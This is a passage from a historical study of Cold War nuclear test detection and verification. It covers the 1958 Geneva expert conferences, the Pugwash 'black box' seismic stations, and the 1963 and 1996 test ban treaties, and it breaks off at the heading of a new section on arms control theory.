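Disputes about compliance grew later. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes complaints that Russia denied flights over Chechnya and within 10 kilometres of its border with Georgia. The treaty bars flights that close to the border of a country that is not a party. Georgia is a party, but Russia applied the rule because it had recognised two breakaway Georgian regions as independent states, which most other parties had not. In September 2019 Russia also refused a flight by the United States and Canada over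 a military exercise.

President Donald Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russian violations, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 November. The United States promised to share some intelligence with allies to make up for the lost flights. Russia then sought a guarantee that the remaining parties would not pass images of its territory to the United States. It did not get one, announced its own withdrawal in January 2021 and left that December. The other parties kept the treaty in force, but it no longer gave them the right to fly over the United States or Russia, the two countries for which Eisenhower had proposed it.

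## Two expert conferences in 1958

Experts from the Soviet bloc and the West met in Geneva twice in the second half of 1958. From 1 July to 21 August they studied how to detect nuclear tests, and their agreed report led to test-ban negotiations and a pause in testing that lasted almost three years. From 10 November to 18 December a different group discussed how to prevent surprise attack, and it broke up without agreeing on an agenda. Mostly the same governments took part in both, so comparing the conferences helps show what experts need in order to agree.

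### An invitation that Dulles expected Moscow to refuse

Several developments, rather than a single shock, led to the Conference of Experts on detecting nuclear tests. Public fear of fallout had grown for several years, and an intense series of Soviet tests raised radioactivity sharply in the spring of 1958. On 31 March, nine days after the series ended, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the other nuclear powers to do the same. The United States was about to begin a large series of its own.

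Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, describe the American response as an attempt to limit the propaganda damage. In a letter in April, President Eisenhower repeated an old suggestion that experts from both sides study how to check compliance. Secretary of State Dulles thought Moscow was extremely unlikely to accept. On 28 April Eisenhower signed a second letter, which the State Department had drafted without consulting the Pentagon or the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Khrushchev accepted on 9 May, before the administration had decided whether it wanted a test ban.

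By then the Americans had developed the idea of a monitoring system but had not fully designed one. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had concluded that a practical system could identify explosions in the Soviet Union and China, except for some small underground ones, according to the State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*. The panel had no seismologist. Public estimates of how many monitoring posts the Soviet Union would need ranged from ten to more than a hundred, and no official had decided how small an explosion the system had to detect.

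### The delegations

The West sent one delegation, drawn from the United States, Britain, France and Canada and led by James Fisk, a physicist and vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations, but Herbert Scoville, an adviser on the Western side, recalls in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the other three countries only presented papers the Soviets had apparently prepared. Several delegates had first-hand experience of nuclear weapons programs. Ernest Lawrence had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and Igor Tamm had led a Soviet group working on one.

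The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet scientists, but their delegation also included Semen Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions, yet Jacobson and Stein report that he obviously played a crucial part in deciding the Eastern position. The Americans brought only three diplomats, all fairly junior advisers. Dulles had told the press that the scientists' job was purely technical: "I do not anticipate that there will be any need for political guidance."

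The delegates had good access to their governments but less reason to trust one another, because neither side would reveal how well its own detection system worked. Fedorov tried to impress the Americans by listing the times of 32 explosions in their current Pacific series, when Washington had announced only fourteen. The Americans had attempted 32, but two had failed to go off. Jacobson and Stein suggest that Soviet ships may have got the list from American radio traffic.

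### Four ways to detect an explosion

The conference began with two days of argument over whether a successful result would commit governments to stop testing. The Soviets wanted that commitment in advance, the West refused, and the Soviets gave way. The experts then examined four methods.

| Method | What it records | Where it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic | Pressure waves in air or water | Explosions in the air up to at least 30 km, and in the oceans | Meteors and volcanoes can produce similar signals |
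| Radioactive debris | Fallout collected on the ground or by aircraft | Explosions that release material into the air | Slow from the ground, politically sensitive from the air |
| Radio | A pulse caused by the explosion's gamma rays | Explosions on or above the surface | Lightning produces similar signals, and a tester might shield the device |
| Seismic | Waves through the earth | Deep underground explosions, which no other method detects | Earthquakes |

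Scoville describes how the experts settled an early dispute about acoustic waves. The Soviet scientists had claimed long detection ranges on theoretical grounds. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 measurements from real tests and found that the ranges were much shorter. The Soviets accepted these conclusions with minor changes. Both sides judged claims by the same standards, which is part of Haas's definition of an epistemic community.

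Collecting debris by aircraft revived the worry about espionage that had defeated Open Skies. An aircraft could get a useful sample within two to five days, while a ground post might need up to 20. After several weeks the Soviets agreed to occasional flights over national territory, provided that the country being overflown supplied the aircraft and foreigners flew only as observers. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 later settled the same problem in a similar way.

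Seismic detection was the hardest problem. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so every station first records a push away from the source. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and some stations usually record a pull first. A clear pull at any station therefore rules out an explosion. To apply this test, the experts wanted a strong signal at five or more stations. But they based their estimate of signal strength mostly on a single underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, conducted in Nevada in September 1957.

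### From 650 posts to 170

Fedorov proposed a worldwide network of 100 to 110 control posts. The Western scientists estimated that it would identify only 5 per cent of one-kiloton underground explosions, 50 per cent at five kilotons and 90 per cent at 20. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts, and Fedorov made clear that this was unacceptable. On 5 August the British physicist William Penney presented a compromise of about 170 posts, designed for five-kiloton explosions, and the two sides agreed on a system of this kind within a week.

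The final design had 160 to 170 posts on land, including 60 on islands, and about ten ships. Each post would have about 30 specialists. Scoville expected 15 to 20 posts in the Soviet Union. The network would have a good chance of identifying above-ground explosions down to one kiloton. It would recognise about 90 per cent of continental earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton underground explosion, but only a small percentage of those equivalent to one kiloton. It would have no specific equipment for explosions at altitudes above 30 to 50 kilometres.

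That left 20 to 100 earthquakes a year, equivalent to five kilotons or more, that could not be ruled out as explosions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* put this at two to eight suspicious events a month. The experts agreed that an international team could visit the site of such an event, but said little about how. Proof would be hard to find, because even after Rainier, when investigators knew exactly where the explosion was, they needed more than two months to reach radioactive material.

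Jacobson and Stein argue that the scientists had made political decisions that were treated as technical, and they dispute the more optimistic reading that scientists had solved a problem diplomats could not. The scientists could use seismology to determine what 110, 170 or 650 posts would detect, but not how large a secret test the United States could tolerate or how many foreigners the Soviet Union should admit. Fisk asked Washington whether the risk in Penney's system was acceptable and received no answer. He had also suggested a report describing all three systems, which would have left the choice to governments, but Fedorov would accept a report on only one.

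### Test-ban talks and a moratorium

On 22 August, the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban on the basis of the experts' report. He said the United States would stop testing for a year from the start of talks if the Soviet Union also refrained. Negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November, and then all three nuclear powers stopped testing.

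The report helped produce this offer, though politics also mattered. The State Department wanted to avoid another propaganda defeat, and Dulles was becoming interested in a ban that might limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon and the AEC thought a ban without other disarmament would endanger American security. Eisenhower therefore made the halt depend on progress in other arms control, a condition the United States and Britain dropped in January 1959.

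### The new data from Nevada

Between 21 September and 30 October 1958, just before the moratorium, the United States set off eight underground explosions in Nevada. Only two of them, Logan at five kilotons and Blanca at 19, produced enough data for a useful analysis of detection. On 5 January 1959 American negotiators told Tsarapkin that the results had undermined the experts' conclusions. The reasoning had four steps:

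1. **Rainier had been weaker than it seemed.** The seven stations used to measure it gave readings for Logan and Blanca about 0.2 magnitudes higher than the average from a larger set of 17. Analysts had also disregarded three stations that had recorded nothing from Rainier. They now lowered its estimated magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06.
2. **More earthquakes resembled explosions.** Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. If an explosion of a given size makes a weaker signal, more earthquakes match it, and the Americans roughly doubled their estimate.
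3. **The first movement was harder to read.** It had to be three times as strong as the background noise, where the experts had assumed twice as strong.
4. **The errors multiplied.** Suppose the number of earthquakes doubles and the unidentified share rises from 10 to 50 per cent. The number of suspicious events then rises tenfold. The Americans estimated an increase of at least that much, from 20–100 a year to 200–1,000 or more.

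To account for the new data, the negotiators would have to raise the threshold to roughly 20 kilotons or accept many more posts and inspections. Tsarapkin refused to reopen the technical report. He argued that new information would always turn up and that a political negotiation needed a fixed basis. He also accused the Americans of using the data to justify ten times as many inspections.

Tsarapkin's suspicion was understandable, but the American scientists had found a real error, and opponents of a ban would probably have leaked it if the administration had kept it secret. The administration presented the error without proposing a remedy because officials doubted they could agree on a reasonable one. They had left the political choice of a safe threshold unresolved the previous summer and still had not made it, so they had no standard for judging how much the new figures mattered. This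 had become a weakness in the negotiations.

Eisenhower's science adviser had appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to see whether the system could recover its lost sensitivity. Eight of its members were geophysicists. The panel reported in March 1959 that better equipment could make up much of the loss and called for a large research programme, which became Project Vela. But when Eastern and Western experts met in late 1959 to discuss the new data, they failed to agree.

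Later research showed that the American corrections of 1959 had overestimated the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union. In March 1962, American and British experts still estimated that Western systems could detect about 125 shallow events there a year, at magnitude 4.75 or slightly less (State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962)). By July the American estimate for earthquakes above 4.75 was only 40. According to Jacobson and Stein, the earlier figures relied on records from 1932 and 1936. The experts of 1958 had still been too optimistic about detection, and an explosion in loose soil turned out to produce a signal about seven times weaker than one in the volcanic rock used for Rainier.

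### A large hole

The other objection concerned deliberate cheating. Edward Teller, by then director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, opposed a test ban and asked scientists to look for ways to evade the Geneva system. They considered exploding a bomb inside a mountain or in a container that expanded like a lung. The idea they kept came from Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force.

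Latter proposed setting off the explosion in a very large underground cavity. When a bomb is packed tightly in rock, the pressure crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. If the cavity is big enough, the pressure on its walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less energy becomes seismic waves. Latter estimated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of several hundred. At a factor of 300, a 30-kiloton explosion would look like one of 0.1 kilotons, far below the system's threshold.

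Bethe had told the Geneva conference that setting off an explosion in a large cavity could not muffle it. In January 1959 he heard Latter's argument that it could, and accepted it in general terms. The State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* records that American and British specialists then concluded that the "large hole" required a re-examination of the control system. The theory stayed secret until late 1959, so critics could argue in public only from the Nevada data, even when they were more worried about the cavity.

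The theory was sound but would have been difficult to use. The Americans planned a cavity for a test of only 0.1 kilotons, and expected it to cost $3.2 million and take almost a year to build. They did not fire a nuclear device in a cavity until December 1966, when the cavity reduced the signal by a factor of about 70. A government could therefore weaken the signal of a small test considerably, but building the cavity might attract attention.

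### The end of the moratorium

A treaty faced political obstacles as well as scientific ones. The negotiators disagreed about whether the control organisation could act against the wishes of a nuclear power, a version of the veto dispute of 1946. In May 1960 the U-2 affair wrecked a summit meeting that had a test ban on its agenda. The United States and Britain had a full draft treaty, the third degree of readiness, by April 1961, but the Soviet Union did not accept it.

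At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced it would resume testing, and carried out about fifty tests in three months. Bethe thought that Soviet laboratories had probably worked at full speed throughout the moratorium and had started specific preparations by March 1961.

Scoville predicted in 1958 that Moscow would openly abandon an agreement rather than risk being caught conducting a secret test. The events of 1961 fit that prediction, although no treaty was in force. His evidence of Soviet good faith was weaker. He cited the Soviets' push for a system that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton, but they had also proposed too few posts to achieve this.

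The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests. Richards and Zavales write in their history of test monitoring that people at the time generally thought seismic methods were inadequate for checking them.

### The Surprise Attack Conference

Khrushchev had suggested the other conference, about surprise attack, on 2 July 1958, the day after the detection experts began work. The launch of the first satellite in October 1957 had shown that Soviet rockets might soon deliver a warhead to another continent with little warning. The United States agreed on 31 July to discuss guarantees against surprise attack, but the two governments meant different things by such guarantees.

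American officials prepared hastily. In June, Dulles asked the president's science advisers for a preliminary look at the problem, and they replied in July after a two-day discussion. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) finished its report on 15 August and described the coming talks as "discussions (not negotiations)". Minshull (1958) explained in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* that in late September officials still had to decide whether the delegation could discuss limits on forces or only inspection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the readiness, location and size of forces out of the talks, according to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

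William Foster, a former deputy secretary of defense, led the American team, and Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, led the Eastern side. Five countries took part on each side. The Western experts brought studies of the weapons that could deliver a surprise attack and of how inspectors might watch aircraft, missiles and ground forces. They wanted to establish what inspection could achieve before anyone discussed limits.

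The Eastern delegations proposed control posts at ports, railway junctions and main roads, with aerial photography over part of Europe. They tied these to cuts in foreign troops and a ban on nuclear weapons in both German states. The West considered the cuts and the ban outside the conference's purpose, while the East regarded inspection without them as a way to gather intelligence. Khrushchev had made the same complaint about Open Skies.

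The conference suspended its work on 18 December and never resumed. The two sides had been trying to answer different questions, so neither had refuted the other's technical findings.

### Why one group agreed and the other didn't

| | Detecting tests | Preventing surprise attack |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can a control system reveal violations of a test ban? | What makes surprise attack possible, and what should governments do about it? |
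| Shared science | Physics, seismology and measurements from past tests | Some knowledge of sensors, but no common way to judge military intentions |
| Preparation | Little over five weeks for the American delegation, with years of detection work behind it | Several months, but little earlier study |
| Instructions | Wide freedom for Western scientists, and a senior diplomat beside the Soviet ones | The West kept to inspection, and the East linked it to force cuts |
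| Political goal | No promise to stop testing, but a test ban was the obvious purpose | No agreed measure for inspectors to verify |

The differences all favoured the Conference of Experts, so two cases cannot show which difference mattered most. Preparation time explains little, because the surprise attack team had longer to prepare. Earlier work probably mattered more. A memorandum published by the State Department said that Americans had studied how to monitor tests more than any other aspect of arms limitation, and cited the Surprise Attack Conference's difficulties to illustrate the gap.

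The possible test ban was probably the most important difference between the two conferences, because it narrowed the question. Once governments have a particular obligation in mind, scientists can ask how a country might break it and which instruments would detect the violation. Nobody had defined an equivalent obligation for surprise attack. A bomber on alert could be preparing to strike or trying to avoid being destroyed on the ground, and a photograph might not show which.

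Loose instructions also helped the detection experts agree, because the Western scientists could compromise in days on a number that the US government might have argued about for months. But the government had not accepted the risk that came with that number, so the agreement was easier to reopen when the data changed.

The conference also fits poorly with the idea that governments need a trusted expert network before they can make progress. The delegates built enough trust to produce a joint report in seven weeks, mainly by checking each other's calculations. The report led to negotiations and a temporary halt, but not to the comprehensive treaty it was meant to support. The case therefore shows only that governments can reach a more limited result without already having such a network.

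### What the failed conference taught the Americans

The historian Jeremi Suri views the Surprise Attack Conference less negatively in a 1997 article in *Diplomatic History*. He criticises Eisenhower's administration for seeking a technological solution to a political problem, but argues that the work helped Americans think about stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first.

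The search for ways to inspect weapons raised the question of whether inspection would always make people safer. As with Open Skies, inspectors who showed that no attack was under way might also show each side where to aim. Hidden or protected missiles are harder to inspect, but they give an attacker more reason to fear retaliation. Goodpaster recorded the president's view in *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* that a surprise attack made little sense while the Soviets had to expect such retaliation. Eisenhower thought it would be at least a few years before they had enough missiles to stop worrying about it.

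This lesson was useful, but the Americans learned much of it from one another while preparing their own papers. It helped them see what to propose next, but it did not bring Soviet experts to the same view.

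## Pugwash and the science of a test ban

The Pugwash conferences were private meetings at which scientists from the Soviet bloc and the West discussed nuclear weapons. They began in 1957 and became the first lasting network of experts from both sides of the Cold War. In September 1962 the participants discussed a new way to monitor underground nuclear tests, and three weeks later the Soviet leader proposed it to the American president. The 1963 test ban treaty still did not cover underground tests.

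### From fallout to a fishing village

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo was much more powerful than expected. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, and one of the crew died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how newspapers around the world covered the accident and made fallout a public issue. The accident helped create an expert network where none had been ready to respond.

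In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a warning about the hydrogen bomb and a call for scientists from all countries to meet. Ten of its eleven signatories won Nobel Prizes, though the physicist Joseph Rotblat won his only in 1995. Only one signatory, Leopold Infeld of Poland, lived in the Communist bloc. Russell had worked on the text with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a Communist-run federation of scientists, but insisted on keeping the federation out of the conference so that the meeting would look neutral.

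Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 at the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Eaton paid for the meeting, but the organisers later cut their ties with him because many Americans thought he was pro-Soviet. A small committee chose whom to invite. One of its first members was Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who had advised the Soviet delegation on atomic control in 1946.

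The participants attended as individuals and talked in private, then published a statement of their main findings. A scientist could therefore try out an idea without committing a government to it. Rotblat, who ran the organisation from London, said in 1967 that at Pugwash "ideas could be ventilated before they were taken up officially".

Some participants had close links to governments. Jerome Wiesner attended the 1960 Moscow conference shortly before he became President Kennedy's science adviser. William Penney, who had proposed the compromise on monitoring posts in 1958, ran Britain's nuclear weapons programme.

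Communist governments supervised their scientists closely. Kraft and colleagues note that these governments sent official delegations, which led one scholar to doubt that Pugwash was always a non-governmental organisation. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, add that Communist Party control ruled out independent participation from Czechoslovakia. Washington also set limits in the early 1960s, when the State Department forbade advisory board members of the US arms control agency to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

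The Soviet state's supervision of its scientists reduced trust, because a Western scientist could not tell whether a Soviet colleague was giving his own opinion. But it probably improved access to the Soviet government, since a delegation that needed the state's permission to travel also had to report to it afterwards.

### Black boxes

By the time the tenth Pugwash conference met in London, from 3 to 7 September 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had both resumed testing. On 27 August the United States and Britain had presented two draft treaties in Geneva, one banning all tests and the other all except underground tests. The full ban would have required foreign inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union had offered three such inspections a year in 1960, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, but withdrew the offer in November 1961.

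The scientists in London discussed sealed automatic seismic stations, which journalists and diplomats called "black boxes". Each station would record tremors without a crew, and its seal would show whether the host country had tampered with it. Unlike the staffed control posts of the 1958 design, the stations would bring few foreigners onto Soviet territory.

On 28 September, Khrushchev (1962) accepted the idea in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, calling it "a sort of mechanical control without men". He offered two or three stations in the most earthquake-prone regions of each nuclear power, with others near the borders. He still maintained that existing instruments were adequate and said he was making the offer to remove American doubts. He had heard that "very prominent" American scientists approved, and concluded that "the scientists are already in agreement".

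Kennedy discussed the letter with his advisers the next day (Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*). Llewellyn Thompson, who had just served as ambassador in Moscow, said that if the stations reported by radio, Washington would notice when one stopped working, but he didn't know how effective the stations would be. Kennedy replied to Khrushchev on 8 October that the suggestion deserved "intensive development" but that his scientists wanted many more than two or three stations (*Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*). They also expected the stations' recordings to leave some tremors unexplained, so he still wanted a modest number of inspections.

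In December Khrushchev named three locations, and the American objections became more specific. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) wrote that all three were outside the areas with the most earthquakes. Stations there would help detect tremors but do less to identify which ones were earthquakes. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent. Khrushchev agreed in January to move two of the three.

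Stations and inspections were partly substitutes. Suppose instruments leave 20 tremors a year unexplained, one of them a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would give a 15 per cent chance of visiting the right site, and seven would give 35 per cent. If better stations reduced the unexplained tremors to eight, three inspections would give almost 38 per cent. A good network of black boxes could therefore have made the three inspections the Soviet Union offered more effective than seven without the network. Three badly placed stations could not have done that, and nobody had tested a sealed station in the Soviet Union to find out how much it would help.

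The two leaders also disagreed about whose idea it was. Khrushchev credited two British scientists, Penney and Edward Bullard, as Kennedy had in October. By December Kennedy said his officials had described it to him as a Soviet proposal. He added that the Americans who signed the statement in London did not represent the government, had not consulted responsible officials and included no seismologists. Khrushchev may have read too much into their signatures, because Soviet scientists would hardly have signed such a document without approval.

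The black box proposal was therefore between the first degree of readiness, an idea, and the second, a design. The network could quickly reach the Soviet leadership, but its American members could not speak for Washington and lacked the expertise to answer the technical questions that followed.

### How many inspections?

On 19 December 1962, about two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections a year. He believed this would settle the matter because he understood that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, that Washington might accept two to four. Dean told Kennedy that he had mentioned only a range of eight to ten.

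| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Autumn 1962 | 8 to 10 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Jacobson and Stein record that Wiesner had also talked with Yevgeni Fedorov, who had led the Soviet scientists in 1958. By most accounts, Wiesner suggested that Kennedy would find it easier to lower the American number if Moscow returned to its old offer of two or three inspections. Wiesner was describing how the two sides might start to bargain, but Fedorov could easily have taken him to mean that three would be enough. Kennedy's letter shows that he had hoped the Soviets would answer his own reduction with an offer of two or three, but that he too regarded such an offer as a step towards a compromise.

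The misunderstanding damaged the negotiations because Khrushchev had taken a political risk. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between the two leaders, visited him in April 1963. Cousins later wrote that Khrushchev had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections by assuring them that it would produce a treaty, and that Khrushchev felt the Americans had made him look foolish. According to an interview with WGBH, President Eisenhower had encouraged Cousins in 1959 to use private dialogue because citizens could explore a question "without penalty to either government". The private conversation behind the misunderstanding did carry a penalty, because Khrushchev had acted on it and the two sides remembered it differently.

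Pugwash was not responsible for this, because Dean and Kuznetsov were officials and Wiesner worked for the president. Pugwash published a statement after each conference, but nobody had drawn up an agreed record of these conversations.

The gap might have remained even without the misunderstanding. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in March 1963 that Washington had come down to seven inspections while Moscow refused to go above three. Each leader had domestic reasons to stop there. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and Khrushchev said in January that he considered inspection unnecessary and was offering it only to reach agreement. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* describes an April attempt to break the deadlock with a lump sum of inspections, which Khrushchev received coolly.

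### A ban on the tests that needed no inspectors

Khrushchev signalled in July 1963 that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016). American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled the treaty on 25 July. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. The three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. More than 100 other states joined, but France and China refused.

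The treaty needed no inspectors because each country could detect most of the banned tests with its own instruments. The United States and Britain had accepted this in September 1961, when they proposed an atmospheric ban without international controls. Jacobson and Stein write that the proposal was mainly meant to embarrass the Soviet Union, which had just resumed testing, and that none of its drafters seriously expected Khrushchev to accept. The offer was still genuine, and after making it the West could not easily insist on inspectors for atmospheric tests. In November 1961 the Soviet government cited the offer in support of a similar ban combined with a moratorium on underground tests.

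The last major obstacle was Khrushchev's demand for a moratorium on underground tests. In September 1962 he had called it "impossible" to accept a partial ban if the United States continued testing underground, but by July 1963 he had dropped this condition. Politics explains the change better than advances in seismology do, because the treaty still allowed underground tests. Both leaders wanted an agreement after the Cuban crisis, and Soviet relations with China were breaking down.

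A proposal was ready when the politics changed. The draft partial treaty of August 1962 was already in treaty language, the third degree of readiness, and the Moscow negotiators based most of their text on it. This helps explain how they finished in ten days. It also fits the claim that a ready proposal is necessary, although government lawyers, rather than Pugwash scientists, had written the draft.

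Tim Street, the secretary of British Pugwash, argues that the black-box discussions influenced the treaty. They kept the two leaders talking about verification, which may have helped indirectly. But the treaty doesn't provide for seismic stations, and the British and Americans had put forward its draft before the London conference. In October 1963, the month the treaty took effect, Pugwash's newsletter carried an item headed "Is Pugwash becoming Sterile?"

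In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Wiesner recalled that Kennedy was very disappointed not to get a comprehensive ban. Khrushchev had warned in 1962 that a partial ban would give the public an illusion of progress while governments used underground tests to improve their weapons. He was right about the testing, as both countries later carried out more tests underground than they had conducted in total before the treaty. But the treaty greatly reduced fallout, the danger that had first alarmed the public.

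### American instruments near Semipalatinsk

The sealed stations came up again in official talks between 1977 and 1980, when the Soviet Union agreed in principle to host ten. Those talks ended without a treaty, and the next advance came through private scientists.

In 1983 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, invited members of the Federation of American Scientists to Moscow. The federation had joined a partial boycott of Soviet scientific contacts over the treatment of Andrei Sakharov, but it accepted the invitation, its chairman recalled in a 1989 article in Physics Today. The Americans therefore got to know one of Mikhail Gorbachev's future advisers before Gorbachev took power.

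Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The physicist Frank von Hippel suggests in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2019) that Khrushchev's moratorium of 1958 may have partly inspired Gorbachev. President Reagan did not join, and his officials argued that they could not verify a complete ban.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy to set up seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American seismologists began recording there in July, roughly 200 kilometres from the site. They measured background noise and how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock, which helped them estimate the smallest explosion such stations could detect.

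Despite the agreement, the Soviet Union ended its moratorium and resumed testing in February 1987, and the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the tests. But the project had shown that Moscow would let foreigners operate equipment close to one of its most secret sites. The first recordings came several weeks before the Soviet military accepted inspection at the Stockholm conference in August 1986.

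### Did scientists change Soviet policy?

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the main case for the scientists' influence in *Unarmed Forces*, a 1999 book based on Russian archives and interviews. He argues that transnational groups sometimes played a crucial part in Soviet arms control because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. He explains their influence by how each state was organised. In a centralised state, outsiders have few ways to reach the leader, but a leader they do reach can act quickly. In the United States, scientists can get a hearing more easily, but they have to compete with other groups, and more people can block a proposal.

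The black boxes fit this explanation well. The idea went from a London conference to a Soviet offer in three weeks, while in Washington it went to government specialists, who found it inadequate. But a centralised state can also reverse a decision quickly, as the Soviet Union did when it withdrew its offer of inspections in 1961.

Evangelista also quotes a 1972 Soviet assessment of Pugwash in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023). Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, reported that several of its proposals had later been used in international agreements, including the 1963 treaty. This is useful evidence of what Soviet scientists told their superiors, but Millionshchikov had reason to exaggerate because, as Evangelista acknowledges, he was asking the government to keep supporting the group.

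Later archival work makes Pugwash's influence look harder to measure. Kraft and colleagues point out that many relevant documents remain classified and that informal diplomacy leaves few traces. Their case studies of six countries show governments using Pugwash for their own purposes. Clavarino concludes from the Chinese case that a regime could influence the network as well as be influenced by it. Evangelista writes that newer research on the Soviet group gives a much richer account than he could.

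A sceptic can argue that leaders merely used scientists to achieve what they had already decided to do. Khrushchev had sought a test ban since 1958 and disliked foreign inspectors, so an unstaffed station suited him. Gorbachev announced his moratorium almost a year before the American seismologists arrived. But Abrams (2001), in a review of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, writes that the moratorium "did not emerge from a vacuum" and resulted at least partly from the scientists' efforts.

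Both views are partly right. There is little sign that Pugwash made Khrushchev or Gorbachev want a test ban, but scientists did affect the terms Moscow was prepared to offer. Khrushchev offered stations even though he thought existing instruments were sufficient, and Gorbachev admitted Americans even though he could have declared a moratorium without doing so. Neither concession was enough to produce an agreement at the time.

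### The Group of Scientific Experts and the 1996 treaty

The Group of Scientific Experts, an official body, did much of the technical work for a comprehensive test ban. The disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in 1976 after a Swedish proposal, and its members were seismologists and other specialists from East, West and neutral countries. Governments appointed them to design a way of exchanging seismic data, and left the decision about whether to ban tests to diplomats. This narrow task made it easier for the group to keep working when relations were bad. In 1959, by contrast, American and Soviet experts had interpreted the same data along national lines, according to a 1998 article in Physics Today.

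The group tested its designs in increasingly large trials. In 1984 the participating countries exchanged basic measurements of tremors, and in 1991 they also exchanged full recordings. A larger trial began in 1995 with a prototype data centre near Washington. When treaty negotiations opened in January 1994, the diplomats had a verification system that experts from many countries had designed together and partly tested. The system was close to the fourth degree of readiness, although the rest of the treaty still had to be written.

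The opportunity came from politics. The Cold War was over, and Russia, the United States and France had all suspended testing by 1992. Spector reports in *Top Scientists Send Nuclear Test Ban Plea To Bush, Yeltsin* that nine members of Pugwash's executive committee wrote to Presidents Bush and Yeltsin that June asking for a permanent ban. Their chairman, John Holdren, had been on the 1983 visit to Moscow. No single shock led to the negotiations, so they are better evidence about the value of preparation than about how governments react to a frightening event.

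The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Its monitoring system includes 170 seismic stations, about as many as the land posts in the 1958 design. Other stations detect sound waves in the air and the oceans or collect radioactive particles. The treaty avoids the old dispute over annual inspection quotas by letting any party request an on-site inspection, which goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council approve.

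The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors, ratify it. India objected to this condition and blocked the text in Geneva, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

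Most of the monitoring stations already operate, and they detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

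## Arms control theory before arms control talks

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Each promised not to defend its whole territory against the other's missiles, which left most of its own cities exposed. Around 1960, nine years before the negotiations began, American academics had worked out a reason for making such a promise. They had a theory about which weapons make war more likely, though they had not drafted a treaty.

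### The summer study of 1960

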